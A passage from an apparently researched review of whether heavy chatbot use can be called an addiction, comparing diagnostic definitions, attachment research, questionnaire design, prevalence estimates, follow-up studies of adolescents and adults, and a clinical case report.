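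Unlike the WHO's definition of gaming disorder, these definitions set no minimum duration and do not require harm to work, health or relationships. Doug Kitchen, the solar farm operator who calls a chatbot his best friend and has no plans to stop using it, reports no harm. He might well still count as addicted under the two-part definition if an interviewer decided that his attachment was excessive, a term the definition does not explain.

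Garcia's term also groups people who may have little in common. A nurse who cannot send an email without checking it with ChatGPT and a widower who says good night to it every evening would have the same disorder, though she may need more confidence in her writing and he may need more company. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some questionnaires on AI dependence may also mix up emotional and practical reliance.

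### The "AIholic" objection

In *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, the best-known criticism of these ideas, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) object to where the criteria come from. By early 2025, researchers had produced at least four questionnaires for ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders.

*Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use* (2025) describes a "confirmatory approach" to behavioural addiction, in which a researcher takes the signs of drug addiction, replaces the drug with an activity, asks people about it and finds that some of them have the signs. This method can find signs of addiction to almost anything people love. A keen amateur runner, for example, might score highly on a running addiction questionnaire and be perfectly well.

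The 2025 paper concludes that salience and tolerance do not distinguish problematic social media use. If the same is true of chatbots, salience, the most common symptom in the Reddit study, is weak evidence that someone has a problem. Other borrowed criteria can still be useful. For example, someone who has repeatedly tried and failed to stop has a problem whether the activity is drinking, running or using a chatbot.

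Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues also see the worry as part of a history of "moral panics" about new technology. In *Is generative AI use causing mental health problems?*, Montag and Becker (2026) list radio, comic books, television, computer games and social media as earlier examples. This history is a reason to be slow to believe the latest alarm, but it doesn't show whether chatbots are harmful. Montag and Becker add that such worries sometimes prove valid, citing the WHO's recognition of gaming disorder, though some researchers still dispute that diagnosis.

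The strongest objection to calling heavy chatbot use an addiction is the lack of convincing evidence. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues say that calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment. They judged that research on ChatGPT and similar chatbots had not provided it. They warn that if researchers apply the label anyway, people could receive unnecessary treatment and governments could over-regulate tools that benefit many users.

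This claim is about what researchers had shown by early 2025, and it is weaker than the paper's title. *Study: AI chatbots are not addictive* (2025), an article in the Romanian financial newspaper *Bursa*, goes further than the title, saying that the researchers "categorically" refute the idea that people can become addicted. A lack of good evidence that chatbots are addictive doesn't show that they are safe, and in 2025 hardly anyone had been studying them for long enough to know. *Bursa*'s mistake mirrors the one in the *Daily Mail*'s headline a year later.

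### How researchers have answered

Shen and colleagues give the most direct answer. They cite the "AIholic" paper in their introduction as a challenge to the whole idea of chatbot addiction, and offer the Reddit accounts in reply. Those unverified accounts are evidence against the view that no user loses control, but they do not meet the standard that Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues set. Yoon complained in the UBC Science release that some researchers deny the problem. That was unfair to these critics, who had asked for better evidence and listed what it should show.

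Other researchers have changed their terms or contributed to more than one side of the debate. Later in 2025, Yankouskaya and others published a questionnaire on "instrumental and relational dependencies", which avoids the word "addiction" in its title. Ali, who co-wrote *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?*, also co-wrote *The role of artificial intelligence in general, and large language models specifically* (Montag, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which discusses the term "ChatGPT addiction" critically. Montag and Becker have written about the dangers of "pseudo-diagnoses" with Billieux, who co-wrote the "AIholic" paper. These researchers don't form two fixed camps, and several of them seem to be trying to work out which terms the evidence supports.

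### A stricter definition from 2017

Years before ChatGPT, Billieux and nine other researchers proposed a general definition of behavioural addiction in *How can we conceptualize behavioral addiction without pathologizing common behaviors* (Kardefelt-Winther, Heeren and colleagues, 2017), published in the journal *Addiction*. They feared that people would stop taking the field seriously if researchers kept adding everyday activities to the list of addictions. They offered their definition as a starting point and invited others to extend it.

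*Psychometric properties of the Maladaptive Daydreaming Scale* sets out what the definition requires. The behaviour must be clearly different from normal behaviour, including passionate interest. It must cause serious functional impairment or distress, and it must persist over time. Even then, a clinician should not call it an addiction in any of these cases:

- An underlying disorder explains the behaviour.
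- The person has wilfully chosen the activity that causes the impairment.
- The activity is intense and takes time from the rest of life, but causes no impairment or distress.
- The activity is a way of coping, whether or not it helps.

The exclusion for wilful choice would cover, for instance, a man who neglects his job for six months to finish a novel with a chatbot, knowing the risk and thinking it worth taking. It would apply even if his choice was unwise, because he has not lost control of his chatbot use.

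By the end of her story, Hanna, the invented paralegal, chats until three in the morning and has a written warning from her employer. The problem has persisted and is damaging her work. Unlike someone who simply loves fiction, she has tried to quit and failed, so she is not freely choosing to carry on. A clinician would need to ask whether depression explains her chatbot use, but in this example she has never been depressed.

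The remaining criterion is whether Hanna uses the app to cope. She has always opened it to forget a bad day. If that is still her reason, her use is not an addiction under the 2017 definition, even though she has all three ICD-11 features and may lose her job.

Coping seems a weak reason to rule Hanna out completely. *Addiction spectrum disorder* lists gambling to cope with stress or negative feelings among the American manual's signs of gambling disorder. Her motive would therefore count towards a diagnosis if she gambled, yet here it is counted against one. Many people with alcohol problems also drink to cope, and doctors do not rule out addiction for that reason.

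The 2017 definition conflicts even more sharply with the components model. Griffiths requires mood modification, while the 2017 definition excludes use as a coping strategy. Someone who uses a chatbot to escape misery therefore meets one of Griffiths's conditions but is excluded by the 2017 definition. In a reply titled *Behavioural addiction and substance addiction should be defined by their similarities*, Griffiths (2017) argues that an activity counts as an addiction because of what it has in common with drug addiction.

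A later review, *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions* (2026), compares gaming, eating, sex, buying, working and exercise with gambling and alcohol disorders. It supports treating addictive behaviours together, but does not cover chatbots. It also notes that the field lacks rigorous long-term data on whether these problems last and how much they impair people, and cites a five-year study in which excessive involvement was often temporary. Behaviour that resembles addiction at one point in time is therefore weak evidence of a lasting disorder.

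The coping exclusion is still partly worth keeping, since several teenagers on Reddit stopped once they had made friends. It would be better if clinicians also checked whether the behaviour continues after the trouble has passed, as it did for the Reddit user who had left a stressful job. In Hanna's case, a clinician would want to know whether she uses the chatbot just as much when she has had a good week.

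The 2017 definition also does not rule out all new conditions. The daydreaming paper uses it to argue that maladaptive daydreaming, which many of the Reddit roleplayers mentioned, differs from ordinary daydreaming because it damages people's health, daily functioning and relationships. But if maladaptive daydreaming counts as a disorder, the first exclusion could rule out a separate chatbot addiction in those roleplayers.

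### Attachment and addiction

A review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their co-authors concluded that existing studies fall short of showing either true attachment to chatbots or a distinct behavioural addiction, according to *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026). People who write about companion chatbots often treat "attached", "dependent" and "addicted" as stages of one process, but Impram told Dolan that researchers had been using such words "to describe very different experiences".

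In psychology, attachment means more than fondness. John Bowlby set out the idea in 1969, as *AI in Psychotherapy* notes, and the review tests for the four functions of an attachment bond:

- Proximity: the person wants to stay close to the other.
- Safe haven: the person turns to the other when distressed.
- Secure base: the other's support gives the person the confidence to explore the world.
- Separation distress: the person is upset when parted from the other.

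Some features of attachment are easy to find in chatbot users. Kitchen turned to a chatbot after his marriage ended and seems to have used it as a safe haven, and the teenager who could not sleep for fear of losing a chatbot "lover" showed separation distress. A secure base is much harder to demonstrate. An example would be a shy man who joins a walking group because he knows he can talk it over with his chatbot afterwards.

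That example also shows why attachment and addiction need separate tests. A chatbot that gave its user the confidence to go out and meet people would have roughly the opposite effect of an addiction. Addiction can also occur without any attachment, as in compulsive fact-seeking. Evidence of a full attachment bond would therefore add little support for a diagnosis of addiction.

The review covers work from 2010 to 2025 and includes ten peer-reviewed papers and two preprints. These 12 studies examine physical robots, scripted chatbots and modern systems such as ChatGPT, which the review treats separately because they create different conditions for a relationship. In one survey of students who used Replika, 90 per cent reported loneliness and 90 per cent felt moderate to high social support from the app. Feeling supported does not show that the app served as a secure base, or that anyone had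 lost control of their use.

The team's original search records had not survived, so they rechecked every included source, dropped two and added one they had missed. The review is still not exhaustive, and some of its sources concern technology very different from today's chatbots. It is useful mainly as a check on what researchers had measured. It cannot show that attachment or addiction is absent, because researchers who never asked about failed attempts to quit could not have found any.

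Other researchers are more willing to describe these bonds as attachment. Harvard's D3 Institute calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects" because they answer at once, affirm the user and carry little risk of rejection. It cites a study in which Replika users rated themselves as closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. *Human-AI attachment* similarly notes that a partner who responds to every need without criticism can look like an ideal substitute for a person. These findings contradict the review less than they seem to, because closeness is not the same as Bowlby's four functions. The Harvard piece also reports that users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships, which is a good reason to consider Replika and ChatGPT separately.

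Researchers have been cautious about calling even a strong emotional bond with a chatbot an illness. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a 2026 review of what happens when companion chatbots change or disappear, treats emotional dependency as a real risk but says the evidence does not establish it as a clinical disorder.

### A spectrum, or many causes

Vasiliu, a psychiatrist in Bucharest, takes a position between those who propose a disorder and those who reject the word addiction. In a review of 48 publications, he describes a pyramid with three levels of chatbot use. Problematic use, at the base, involves distress or impairment. Dependence, in the middle, means that the person relies on the chatbot and feels a need for it. Addiction, at the top, involves loss of control, tolerance, withdrawal and continued use despite harm. He presents none of these as an established diagnosis.

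A spectrum lets a clinician take someone's difficulties seriously without first deciding whether they are an addict. However, Vasiliu's middle level, dependence, is poorly defined. He says that it includes problematic use, the level below, but also that a dependent person need not have lost control or suffered any clear impairment. Kitchen relies heavily on his chatbot and reports neither distress about it nor damage, so he fits Vasiliu's description of dependence but not problematic use. It makes more sense to treat dependence as a separate question, because dependence and problematic use can each occur without the other.

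Vasiliu is more persuasive about causes. He notes that psychiatrists using current methods often cannot tell whether problematic internet use is a disorder in its own right or a by-product of anxiety, depression, trauma or difficulties with other people. The same uncertainty applies to chatbots, and it affects treatment. If someone stays up talking to a chatbot because they are depressed, taking away the app may leave the depression untouched and remove one of the few things that helped.

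Montag and Becker argue mainly that chatbot use alone will not fully explain why a person develops a mental health problem, since genetics, personality, stress and social support also play a part and affect one another. They consider it an open question whether heavy use is an addiction. They also distinguish relying on AI to get things done from relying on it in place of relationships, and expect the reason for use to matter for health.

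The warning against blaming chatbots for everything is right, but a condition can have many causes and still be an addiction. Genes, stress and the company people keep also affect who develops a drinking problem, and alcohol use disorder is still a diagnosis. The argument behind the warning does rule out the simpler claim that chatbots make people ill regardless of who those people are.

Montag and Becker suggest that researchers test whether the WHO's criteria for gaming disorder can be applied to AI. They want a high bar, with "dramatic consequences". Their hypothetical examples are someone who is as badly affected by falling in love with an AI as by a breakup, and someone who loses a job because they can no longer work without AI.

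The second example needs care, because a translator in an office where everyone uses AI might struggle badly without it yet have no craving. Requiring dramatic consequences could also mean that a problem like Hanna's went unrecognised until she was dismissed. The ICD-11 wording, which requires marked distress or significant impairment, would allow a clinician to act on the written warning.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

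If researchers had a complete record of Hanna's last two years, including her messages, sleep, moods and employer's file, they could answer most of the questions Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues ask. They could see whether she had tried to stop, whether the lateness began after the midnight sessions, and whether she was distressed. But Griffiths and the 2017 group could agree on every event in that record and still disagree about whether she was addicted.

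| Question | Facts or definitions? | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Do some users lose control and suffer harm? | Facts | Clinical interviews, with confirmation from family, school or work |
| Does chatbot use cause the harm? | Facts | Following people over time, and experiments that change their use |
| Does the problem last? | Facts | Repeated checks over years, including after a stressful period ends |
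| Does wider use count as tolerance? | Mostly definitions | A rule on what tolerance means, then data on whether the old uses still satisfy |
| Does using a chatbot to cope rule out addiction? | Definitions | Agreement on whether chatbots should follow the same rule as gambling |
| Is it a separate disorder or part of another? | Both | Evidence of which came first and what treatment helps, plus a rule for cases with two conditions |
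| How much harm is enough? | Definitions | A decision about which mistake is worse: missing people or labelling them wrongly |

Researchers can therefore make progress on the dispute over the "AIholic" paper, because the paper names four kinds of evidence that would support the label, and they can look for each. Evidence will not settle the argument over coping, which is about what psychiatrists want to use the word "addiction" for. A researcher estimating how many people need help can reasonably use a broad definition that includes Hanna. A clinician choosing a treatment has more reason to distinguish a person who cannot stop from one who has nobody else to talk to, even if both stay up late using a chatbot.

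## Questionnaires, surveys and follow-up studies

To find out how common chatbot addiction is, researchers have to question people who use chatbots without trouble, as well as studying self-described addicts on Reddit.

If even 1 per cent of the US adults who use chatbots had lost control of their use, more than a million people would be affected. The Pew Research Center, which surveys representative samples of Americans, found in 2026 that about half of US adults use chatbots and a quarter use them almost daily, according to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature. Some 14 per cent of adults use them for companionship or emotional support. In a 2025 Pew survey, 64 per cent of American teenagers used chatbots, and 28 per cent did so almost daily.

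These figures measure use, not harm, and surveys can get very different answers even to simple questions about use. JCOTS also cites a report in which the UK's AI Security Institute found that about a third of respondents had turned to chatbots for emotional support in the past year. Differences in country, sample or wording may explain the gap from Pew's 14 per cent. For example, someone who once asked ChatGPT how to handle a cruel boss might say they had turned to a chatbot for emotional support in the past year, but not that they use chatbots for it.

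### How answers become a percentage

Yu and colleagues in Taiwan developed one of the better-known questionnaires, the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, using a sample of 1,040 adults. Respondents rate how far they agree with 11 statements. According to Suh, Hadley and Saha's *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), these cover being preoccupied with ChatGPT, struggling to control its use, losing sleep or neglecting tasks, hiding the habit from others, and turning to ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety. One statement is about feeling anxious and irritable without access, and another is about trying to cut down and failing. Each answer scores from 1 point (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), and the researcher adds up the points.

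The total must therefore lie between 11 and 44. Vasiliu describes the same 11 items and four-point answers but gives the range as 11 to 55, which would require a five-point scale. Tiring and İslamoğlu (2026) are similarly inconsistent in *Adaptation Study of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale into Turkish*. They mention five points in the abstract but four in their account of the original scale.

Other researchers have used five points on purpose. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a trial of chatbot use, scored answers from one to five. Suh and colleagues also used five points, and averaged the answers instead of adding them. These choices make it hard to compare studies that appear to use the same scale. For example, a total of 30 is above the midpoint of the original scale but below the midpoint of a five-point version.

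Suh and colleagues also left out the statements about irritability and failed attempts to cut down, because another set of questions in their survey covered similar ground. But failed attempts to cut down are the clearest difference between Hanna's first year with her sea captain and her second, when she kept deleting and reinstalling the app.

To estimate prevalence from questionnaire scores, researchers must pick a cut-off and count the people above it. Ideally, clinicians would interview a few hundred respondents without seeing their scores and decide which of them had the condition. Researchers would then choose the cut-off that best separated those with the condition from those without it. This is difficult with chatbots because psychiatrists have not agreed on a condition to look for, though they could adapt the WHO's criteria for gaming disorder as a stand-in.

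Without such interviews, researchers sometimes take the cut-off from the questionnaire itself. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Initial Psychometric Evaluation of the Problematic Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Scale*, surveyed pupils at 72 schools in the Chinese city of Wenzhou and analysed answers from 19,484 who had used generative AI. They adapted ten statements from a smartphone addiction scale and kept eight, which gives totals from 8 to 32. They then used a statistical method called latent class analysis to sort the pupils into three groups by their patterns of answers. The highest-scoring group contained 7.2 per cent of the pupils, and a cut-off of 20.5 picked it out almost perfectly. This was to be expected, because the group and the total came from the same eight answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against using the cut-off to diagnose or screen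 anyone.

A cut-off based on total scores can miss the pupil a clinician would probably worry about more. For example, one hypothetical pupil mildly agrees with five of the statements (3 points each) and mildly disagrees with the other three (2 points each), so he scores 21, above the cut-off. Another strongly agrees that she has tried and failed to cut down, that late-night use has damaged her sleep, and that her schoolwork has suffered. She strongly disagrees with everything else, so she scores 17, below the cut-off.

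Wang and colleagues made this worse by dropping two statements, one about carrying on despite trouble with other people and the other about using AI for longer than intended. They removed them because the answers did not fit closely enough with the rest, although a method better suited to four-point answers gave less reason to remove them. Yet continuing despite harm is one of the WHO's three features of gaming disorder. A scale looks consistent when its statements all measure much the same thing, so removing a statement can improve consistency even if a clinician would want to ask about it.

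### What the questionnaires measure

The usual way to make a new scale is to collect statements from old ones, change the name of the technology and discard the statements that perform badly. Isbulan, Ergene and Demirhan (2026), in *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?*, did this with Turkish undergraduates. They wrote 36 statements, drawing on scales for internet, smartphone and gaming addiction. Eight experts reviewed them, and the team cut 12 as repetitive or unclear. They tried the remaining 24 on 429 students, cut six more and tested the final 18 on another 490 students. They also included a statement that three plus five is eight, to identify students who weren't reading.

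This procedure can show that answers to a set of statements are correlated, but not that the statements measure an addiction. Isbulan and colleagues then gave the scale to 803 more students and found that daily users scored higher on all four of its parts: salience, excessive dependency, mood modification and functional impairment. This result would be expected if the scale measured addiction, but also if it largely measured how important AI was in a student's work.

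Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, tried harder to find out what is specific to chatbots. They interviewed 31 Chinese students who had rated their own dependence above 7.88 out of 9, the average among the 64 students screened. The interviews suggested features that older scales lacked, including "virtual intimacy" and "cognitive outsourcing" (handing one's thinking over to the chatbot). But the team based its interview questions on existing addiction research and took many of its 51 draft statements from existing scales. Statistical analysis reduced the statements to 20, grouped under uncontrollability, withdrawal, mood modification and negative impact, with no separate heading for virtual intimacy or cognitive outsourcing.

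The Turkish version of the ChatGPT scale has limited statistical support. Tiring and İslamoğlu used answers from 301 adults to test whether all 11 statements measure a single thing, and they rate the fit as weak to moderate. They used the same people both to look for the structure and to confirm it, which makes a favourable result more likely. The participants also reported few problems, as the averages for the 11 statements add up to about 17, not far above the minimum total.

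Four researchers in Italy reviewed this literature in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*. They searched two large databases in July 2025 and selected 37 studies from 1,664 records. Almost all were surveys, and most were cross-sectional, meaning that the researchers questioned each person only once. Seventeen studies came from China, four from Peru and three from the Philippines, and 20 of the 37 sampled college or university students. Most of the evidence on problematic AI use therefore comes from young people under academic pressure, many of them in China.

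The reviewers found three meanings of "problematic AI use":

- Addiction or compulsive use, in which a person cannot control the behaviour.
- Cognitive over-reliance, in which a person hands over thinking they could or should do themselves.
- Psychological and emotional dependence, in which a person forms a bond with the AI.

The reviewers then compared each study's stated subject with its questions, and the two often did not match. Six studies set out to examine emotional dependence, but four of them used questions about addictive behaviour, and only one clearly measured an emotional bond. Another study took some of its statements from a scale for fast-food addiction.

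The reviewers found that one scale combines statements about quite different things. "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" is about control, while "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" is about attachment. A third statement, about always preferring ChatGPT for finding information, may reflect only satisfaction with the product. Adding up the answers gives a single score that could reflect any of these. The same problem affects *Problematic generative AI use and mental health risks among Chinese university students*, a 2026 study whose eight items range from failed attempts to cut down to emotional dependence and reduced independent thinking.

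Five of the other studies used a scale called Dependence on AI, which has parts on fear of personal obsolescence and the need to appear up to date. A translator who fears that AI will replace her could score highly on these parts even if she uses AI as little as possible.

Borrowed criteria can also miss problems. Someone who has calmly stopped seeing friends because he prefers a chatbot may feel no craving or growing need for it. The Italian reviewers think this may be one reason researchers have measured chatbot romance and social withdrawal so little, even though newspapers write about them often.

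### How common is it?

Published prevalence figures differ by as much as sixfold. Vasiliu reports a survey in Zimbabwe in which 32.7 per cent of 248 undergraduates showed "addictive patterns". Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder*, put prevalence at 5 to 10 per cent. They began with the nine American criteria for internet gaming disorder, tested a long questionnaire on 1,508 people in China and the United States, and kept the best-performing statement for each criterion. They then gave the nine statements to a new sample of 1,426 people.

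| Study | Who answered | Questions | How the researchers drew the line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwean survey, reported by Vasiliu | 248 undergraduates | Not given in his review | Not given in his review | 32.7% |
| Chinese adolescent panel, reported by Vasiliu | 5,057 adolescents, then 3,843 | Five, adapted from a smartphone scale | A threshold nobody had formally validated | 17.14%, then 24.19% |
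| Wang and colleagues | 19,484 Chinese pupils who had used generative AI | Eight, adapted from a smartphone scale | Statistical grouping | 7.2% |
| Sun and colleagues | 1,426 people in China and the US | Nine, based on gaming criteria | Statistical grouping | 5–10% |

The Zimbabwean and Chinese surveys used different questions and cut-offs with different groups of people, so the table can't be used to conclude that Zimbabwean students are more addicted than Chinese pupils. Neither sample is a good guide to its whole country, because the Zimbabwean survey was small and covered only undergraduates, and the Chinese pupils all came from one city.

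The Zimbabwean figure may partly reflect ordinary study. Vasiliu reports that the evidence of compulsive checking was an average of 18.3 interactions with AI a day, but a student could reach that number while revising one essay. More worryingly, he also reports that 65.8 per cent had tried and failed to use AI less. It is unclear from his review whether this is two-thirds of all the students or of those classed as addicted. If it is all the students, at least half of those who had failed to cut down did not count as addicted.

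The 7.2 per cent in Wenzhou is a share of pupils who had used generative AI, and almost half of those who returned a questionnaire never had. Including the non-users reduces the figure to about 3.6 per cent, which is the figure a school would need when planning support for its pupils. Most pupils scored low, and 37.8 per cent strongly disagreed with all eight statements.

A further problem would remain even with an excellent questionnaire. Suppose that 1 per cent of chatbot users truly have an addiction, and that a questionnaire is 90 per cent sensitive and 90 per cent specific. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. Among 1,000 users:

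- Ten have the condition, and nine of them screen positive.
- The other 990 do not have it, but 99 of them screen positive anyway.
- In total, 108 people screen positive, which is 10.8 per cent.

Only nine of those 108 people, or about 8 per cent, have the condition. Reporting the survey result as an addiction rate would overstate the true rate almost elevenfold. If a doctor used the questionnaire alone to decide whom to treat, 11 of every 12 patients treated would not have the condition.

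The general rule is:

share who screen positive = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

A questionnaire with 90 per cent specificity would flag 10 per cent of users even if none of them had the condition. Results of 5 to 10 per cent therefore can't show by themselves that the condition is common, or even that it exists. The Zimbabwean result of 32.7 per cent is harder to explain in this way. If the true rate were 1 per cent, the questionnaire would have to flag almost a third of the students who were well, rather than a tenth. That could happen if its questions counted ordinary heavy use as addiction.

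A questionnaire can also miss real cases, as with the hypothetical pupil who scored 17. To correct for both kinds of error, researchers could interview some high scorers and some low scorers, estimate the questionnaire's sensitivity and specificity, and adjust the survey figure. Ideally, they would start from a random sample of a whole population, as Pew does when it asks about chatbot use.

### Loneliness, depression and anxiety

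Survey results are more consistent on who scores highly than on how many people have a problem. In the studies that *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* covers, people with more signs of compulsive AI use also tended to be more depressed, lonelier and more socially anxious. All four studies that looked at depression found a link with compulsive use, though its strength varied a lot. Low self-esteem and using AI to escape problems were also associated with higher scores.

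The reviewers also name being younger and being male as risk factors. In Yu and colleagues' Taiwanese sample, men also scored higher than women, but Isbulan and colleagues found no difference between the sexes among Turkish students.

The Wenzhou survey gives the clearest idea of how strong these links are, because it is so large. Scores for problematic AI use had a correlation of 0.40 with symptoms of depression, 0.39 with anxiety and 0.37 with insomnia, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A correlation of 0.40 means that differences in depression account for about 16 per cent of the variation in AI scores, so many pupils have one problem without the other.

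The strongest correlation, 0.41, was with addiction to short videos. Some pupils may find it hard to put down any screen, in which case a separate diagnosis for each app would seem excessive. Some of the overlap may also come from the questions, since pupils who readily agree with one statement about losing control of a technology may readily agree with another.

Chen and colleagues found that students with higher dependence scores tended to report lower well-being, and that withdrawal and negative impact were the parts of dependence most closely tied to other problems. This suggests that questions about distress and harm are more informative than questions about enthusiasm. But the finding partly reflects overlap between the questions, because a student who reports that AI has damaged their life is also likely to report low well-being.

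A one-off survey cannot show whether compulsive chatbot use comes before or after the problems associated with it. Vasiliu cites a study of 2,602 ChatGPT users in Vietnam in which compulsive use was associated with anxiety, burnout and poor sleep. The researchers proposed that compulsive use leads to anxiety and burnout, which then disturb sleep. But poor sleep might instead lead to compulsive use, and answers collected at a single time would look much the same.

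### Chinese adolescents questioned twice

The best-known attempt to find out which comes first is a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues, *AI technology panic*. They surveyed 5,057 Chinese adolescents, aged about 13 on average, and 3,843 of them again a school semester later. Each time, the pupils rated five statements about AI dependence. They also answered 12 questions about their reasons for using AI, which the researchers grouped into escape, company, entertainment and getting things done.

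According to Vasiliu, 17.14 per cent of the pupils were dependent on AI at first and 24.19 per cent were a semester later. Adolescents with more symptoms of anxiety or depression at the start tended to become more dependent, but those who were more dependent at the start did not go on to have worse mental health.

Dropout could explain part of the increase in dependence. About a quarter of the pupils left between the two surveys, and if most of them had no problem, the percentage would have gone up even if nobody had changed. But even if none of those who left had been dependent, the share would have risen only to about 22.6 per cent, assuming that the first figure covers all 5,057 pupils. Some pupils' answers must therefore have changed, possibly because more of them had started using AI. Wang and colleagues also point out that nobody had formally validated the threshold for dependence.

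The two percentages also don't show whether the same pupils were dependent both times. All of the first group may have remained dependent while others joined them, or most may have recovered while a larger number of other pupils became dependent. The first pattern would look like a lasting disorder and the second like a phase, and that difference matters more for a diagnosis than the increase does.

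To study the order of events, the researchers used a cross-lagged model. It consists of two equations, which the researchers estimate together:

- later dependence = *a* × earlier dependence + *b* × earlier mental health problems + error
- later mental health problems = *c* × earlier mental health problems + *d* × earlier dependence + error

The "cross" effects, *b* and *d*, are the numbers that matter. If two girls have the same dependence score in September but one is much more anxious, a positive *b* means that the anxious girl will usually have the higher dependence score by the end of the semester. If two boys are equally anxious in September but one depends much more on AI, a positive *d* means that the more dependent boy will usually be more anxious by the end. Huang and colleagues found evidence that *b* is positive, but not that *d* is.

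This is better evidence than a single survey can give, because it takes account of where each pupil started. It weighs against the idea that AI dependence was making large numbers of these adolescents anxious or depressed within a few months. But it is not an experiment, and the result could mislead in several ways:

- Something the researchers did not measure may cause both problems at different speeds. Bullying might make a child anxious within weeks and drive her to a chatbot months later.
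- Five statements give only a rough measure of dependence. If anxious pupils were already more dependent than their scores showed, some of that hidden dependence would appear in the model as an effect of anxiety.
- With two rounds of questions, researchers cannot properly separate lasting differences between pupils from changes within the same pupil. For that they need at least three.
- Harm may take longer than a semester, or affect too few pupils to change the average. A diagnosis would be for those few.

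Pupils' use of AI for escape or company helped explain the link between earlier mental health problems and later dependence, while their use of it for entertainment or getting things done did not. A miserable 13-year-old who uses a chatbot to forget school or have someone to talk to seems more at risk than one who uses it for algebra. Sun and colleagues cite this result in arguing that problematic AI use resembles the kind of gaming disorder found in anxious and depressed players who game to escape.

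These findings make it more plausible that chatbot dependence in adolescents often results from other distress. Many of these pupils would therefore not qualify under the 2017 definition of behavioural addiction, although earlier distress does not rule out a separate condition, just as it does not with drinking.

### Adults a year later

Suh and colleagues followed a much smaller group of adults for longer. In August 2025 they sent a survey to people who had taken part in a five-week experiment on social and emotional AI use the previous summer, and 114 of the original 149 replied. A year earlier, these participants had answered the same questions about their reasons for using AI as the Chinese adolescents did.

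The results partly match those of the Chinese study. People who had used AI to escape or for company reported more problematic use a year later, but so did people who had used it for entertainment or to get things done. Huang and colleagues looked for reasons for using AI that connect poor mental health to dependence, while Suh and colleagues looked for reasons that predict problematic use in anyone. A practical motive could therefore predict problematic use in the second study without having any link to depression.

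Suh and colleagues found that what people used AI for explained more than how often they used it. Even among people with practical motives, emotional use accounted for almost all of the link with later problems. A man might start by asking a chatbot about spreadsheets, later mention his divorce, and within a year be unable to sleep without talking to it. This path is plausible and fits the idea that hours of use alone are a poor sign of trouble. However, turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety is also one of the signs of problematic use on the ChatGPT scale the team adapted. Part of the link between emotional and problematic use may therefore come from asking about nearly the same thing twice.

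The two studies seem to disagree about mental health. Of the personal characteristics that Suh and colleagues examined, only age was reliably associated with problematic use. Loneliness, mental health status and impulsivity were not, but they may still matter. If loneliness had a modest true correlation of 0.2 with later problematic use, a study of 114 people would miss it about four times in ten. The participants were also adults who had volunteered for an AI experiment, and they may have little in common with Chinese schoolchildren.

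A more basic limitation is that Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only in the final survey, so they cannot tell whether someone developed a problem during the year or already had one at the start. Huang and colleagues asked about dependence both times, so they could take earlier dependence into account. The adult study is therefore good evidence that motives can help identify who will have problems later, but weaker evidence that those motives caused the problems.

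*Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* is a larger follow-up study that covers 3,533 Japanese adults over six months. It separates uses such as conversation, seeking advice, programming and translation, but its outcome is well-being rather than addiction, with loneliness as a possible link between ChatGPT use and well-being. A study of addiction would also need to ask about failed attempts to quit, because well-being can fall without any loss of control, and a person who cannot stop may still report feeling fine.

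## Clinical case reports and treatment

A diagnosis depends most on a clinician's interview with the person, which surveys don't include. Doctors have described only a few patients in detail, and several had delusions as well as a heavy chatbot habit.

### The man with five virtual lovers

*ChatGPT Addiction* (Lin, 2024), published in the *Taiwanese Journal of Psychiatry*, describes one of the earliest published cases. As Vasiliu retells it, the patient was a 50-year-old man with a history of depression but none of addiction. He gave ChatGPT a female identity with the looks and personality of an idol he admired, and role-played with her every day, inventing new details over time. He eventually had five virtual lovers, all based on the same idol, and spent about two hours a day with them. His sleep and work suffered, and he was ruminating and under considerable stress.

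He kept using ChatGPT. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced the five lovers with two characters who resembled caring sisters, and he kept love out of the conversations. He gradually improved over the next ten days, thanks to what Vasiliu calls "conscientious self-management".

That recovery is hard to reconcile with the word "addiction" in the title. The man changed the rules of his habit and kept to them, which suggests he had a good deal of control over it, and Vasiliu mentions no failed attempt to stop. Vasiliu also traces the damage to the man's infatuation with the idol, which the chatbot made worse, so dropping the love stories may have worked because it treated the infatuation. But the good result does not rule out an addiction, since many people with a drinking problem can go ten days without alcohol.

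Lin explains the case as "dual parasocial interaction". A parasocial relationship is a one-sided bond with a media figure, such as a fan's love for a singer. This man had such a bond, and he also had a simulated version of the same person that answered him. Lin proposes that each relationship strengthens the other, which makes the combination unusually hard to resist. This is a reasonable guess, but one case is not enough to test it. It would apply equally to the Reddit user who was attached to a television character called Tom.

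People tend to see a doctor when they feel at their worst, so many would feel somewhat better ten days later whatever the doctor did. Even a study of a single patient can have a stronger design. He could have recorded his sleep and stress for two weeks before and two weeks after the change, and then, if he and his psychiatrist thought it safe, brought one of the lovers back for a while. If his sleep got worse each time the romance returned and better each time it stopped, the link would be fairly convincing, at least in his case.

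### Italy's addiction services

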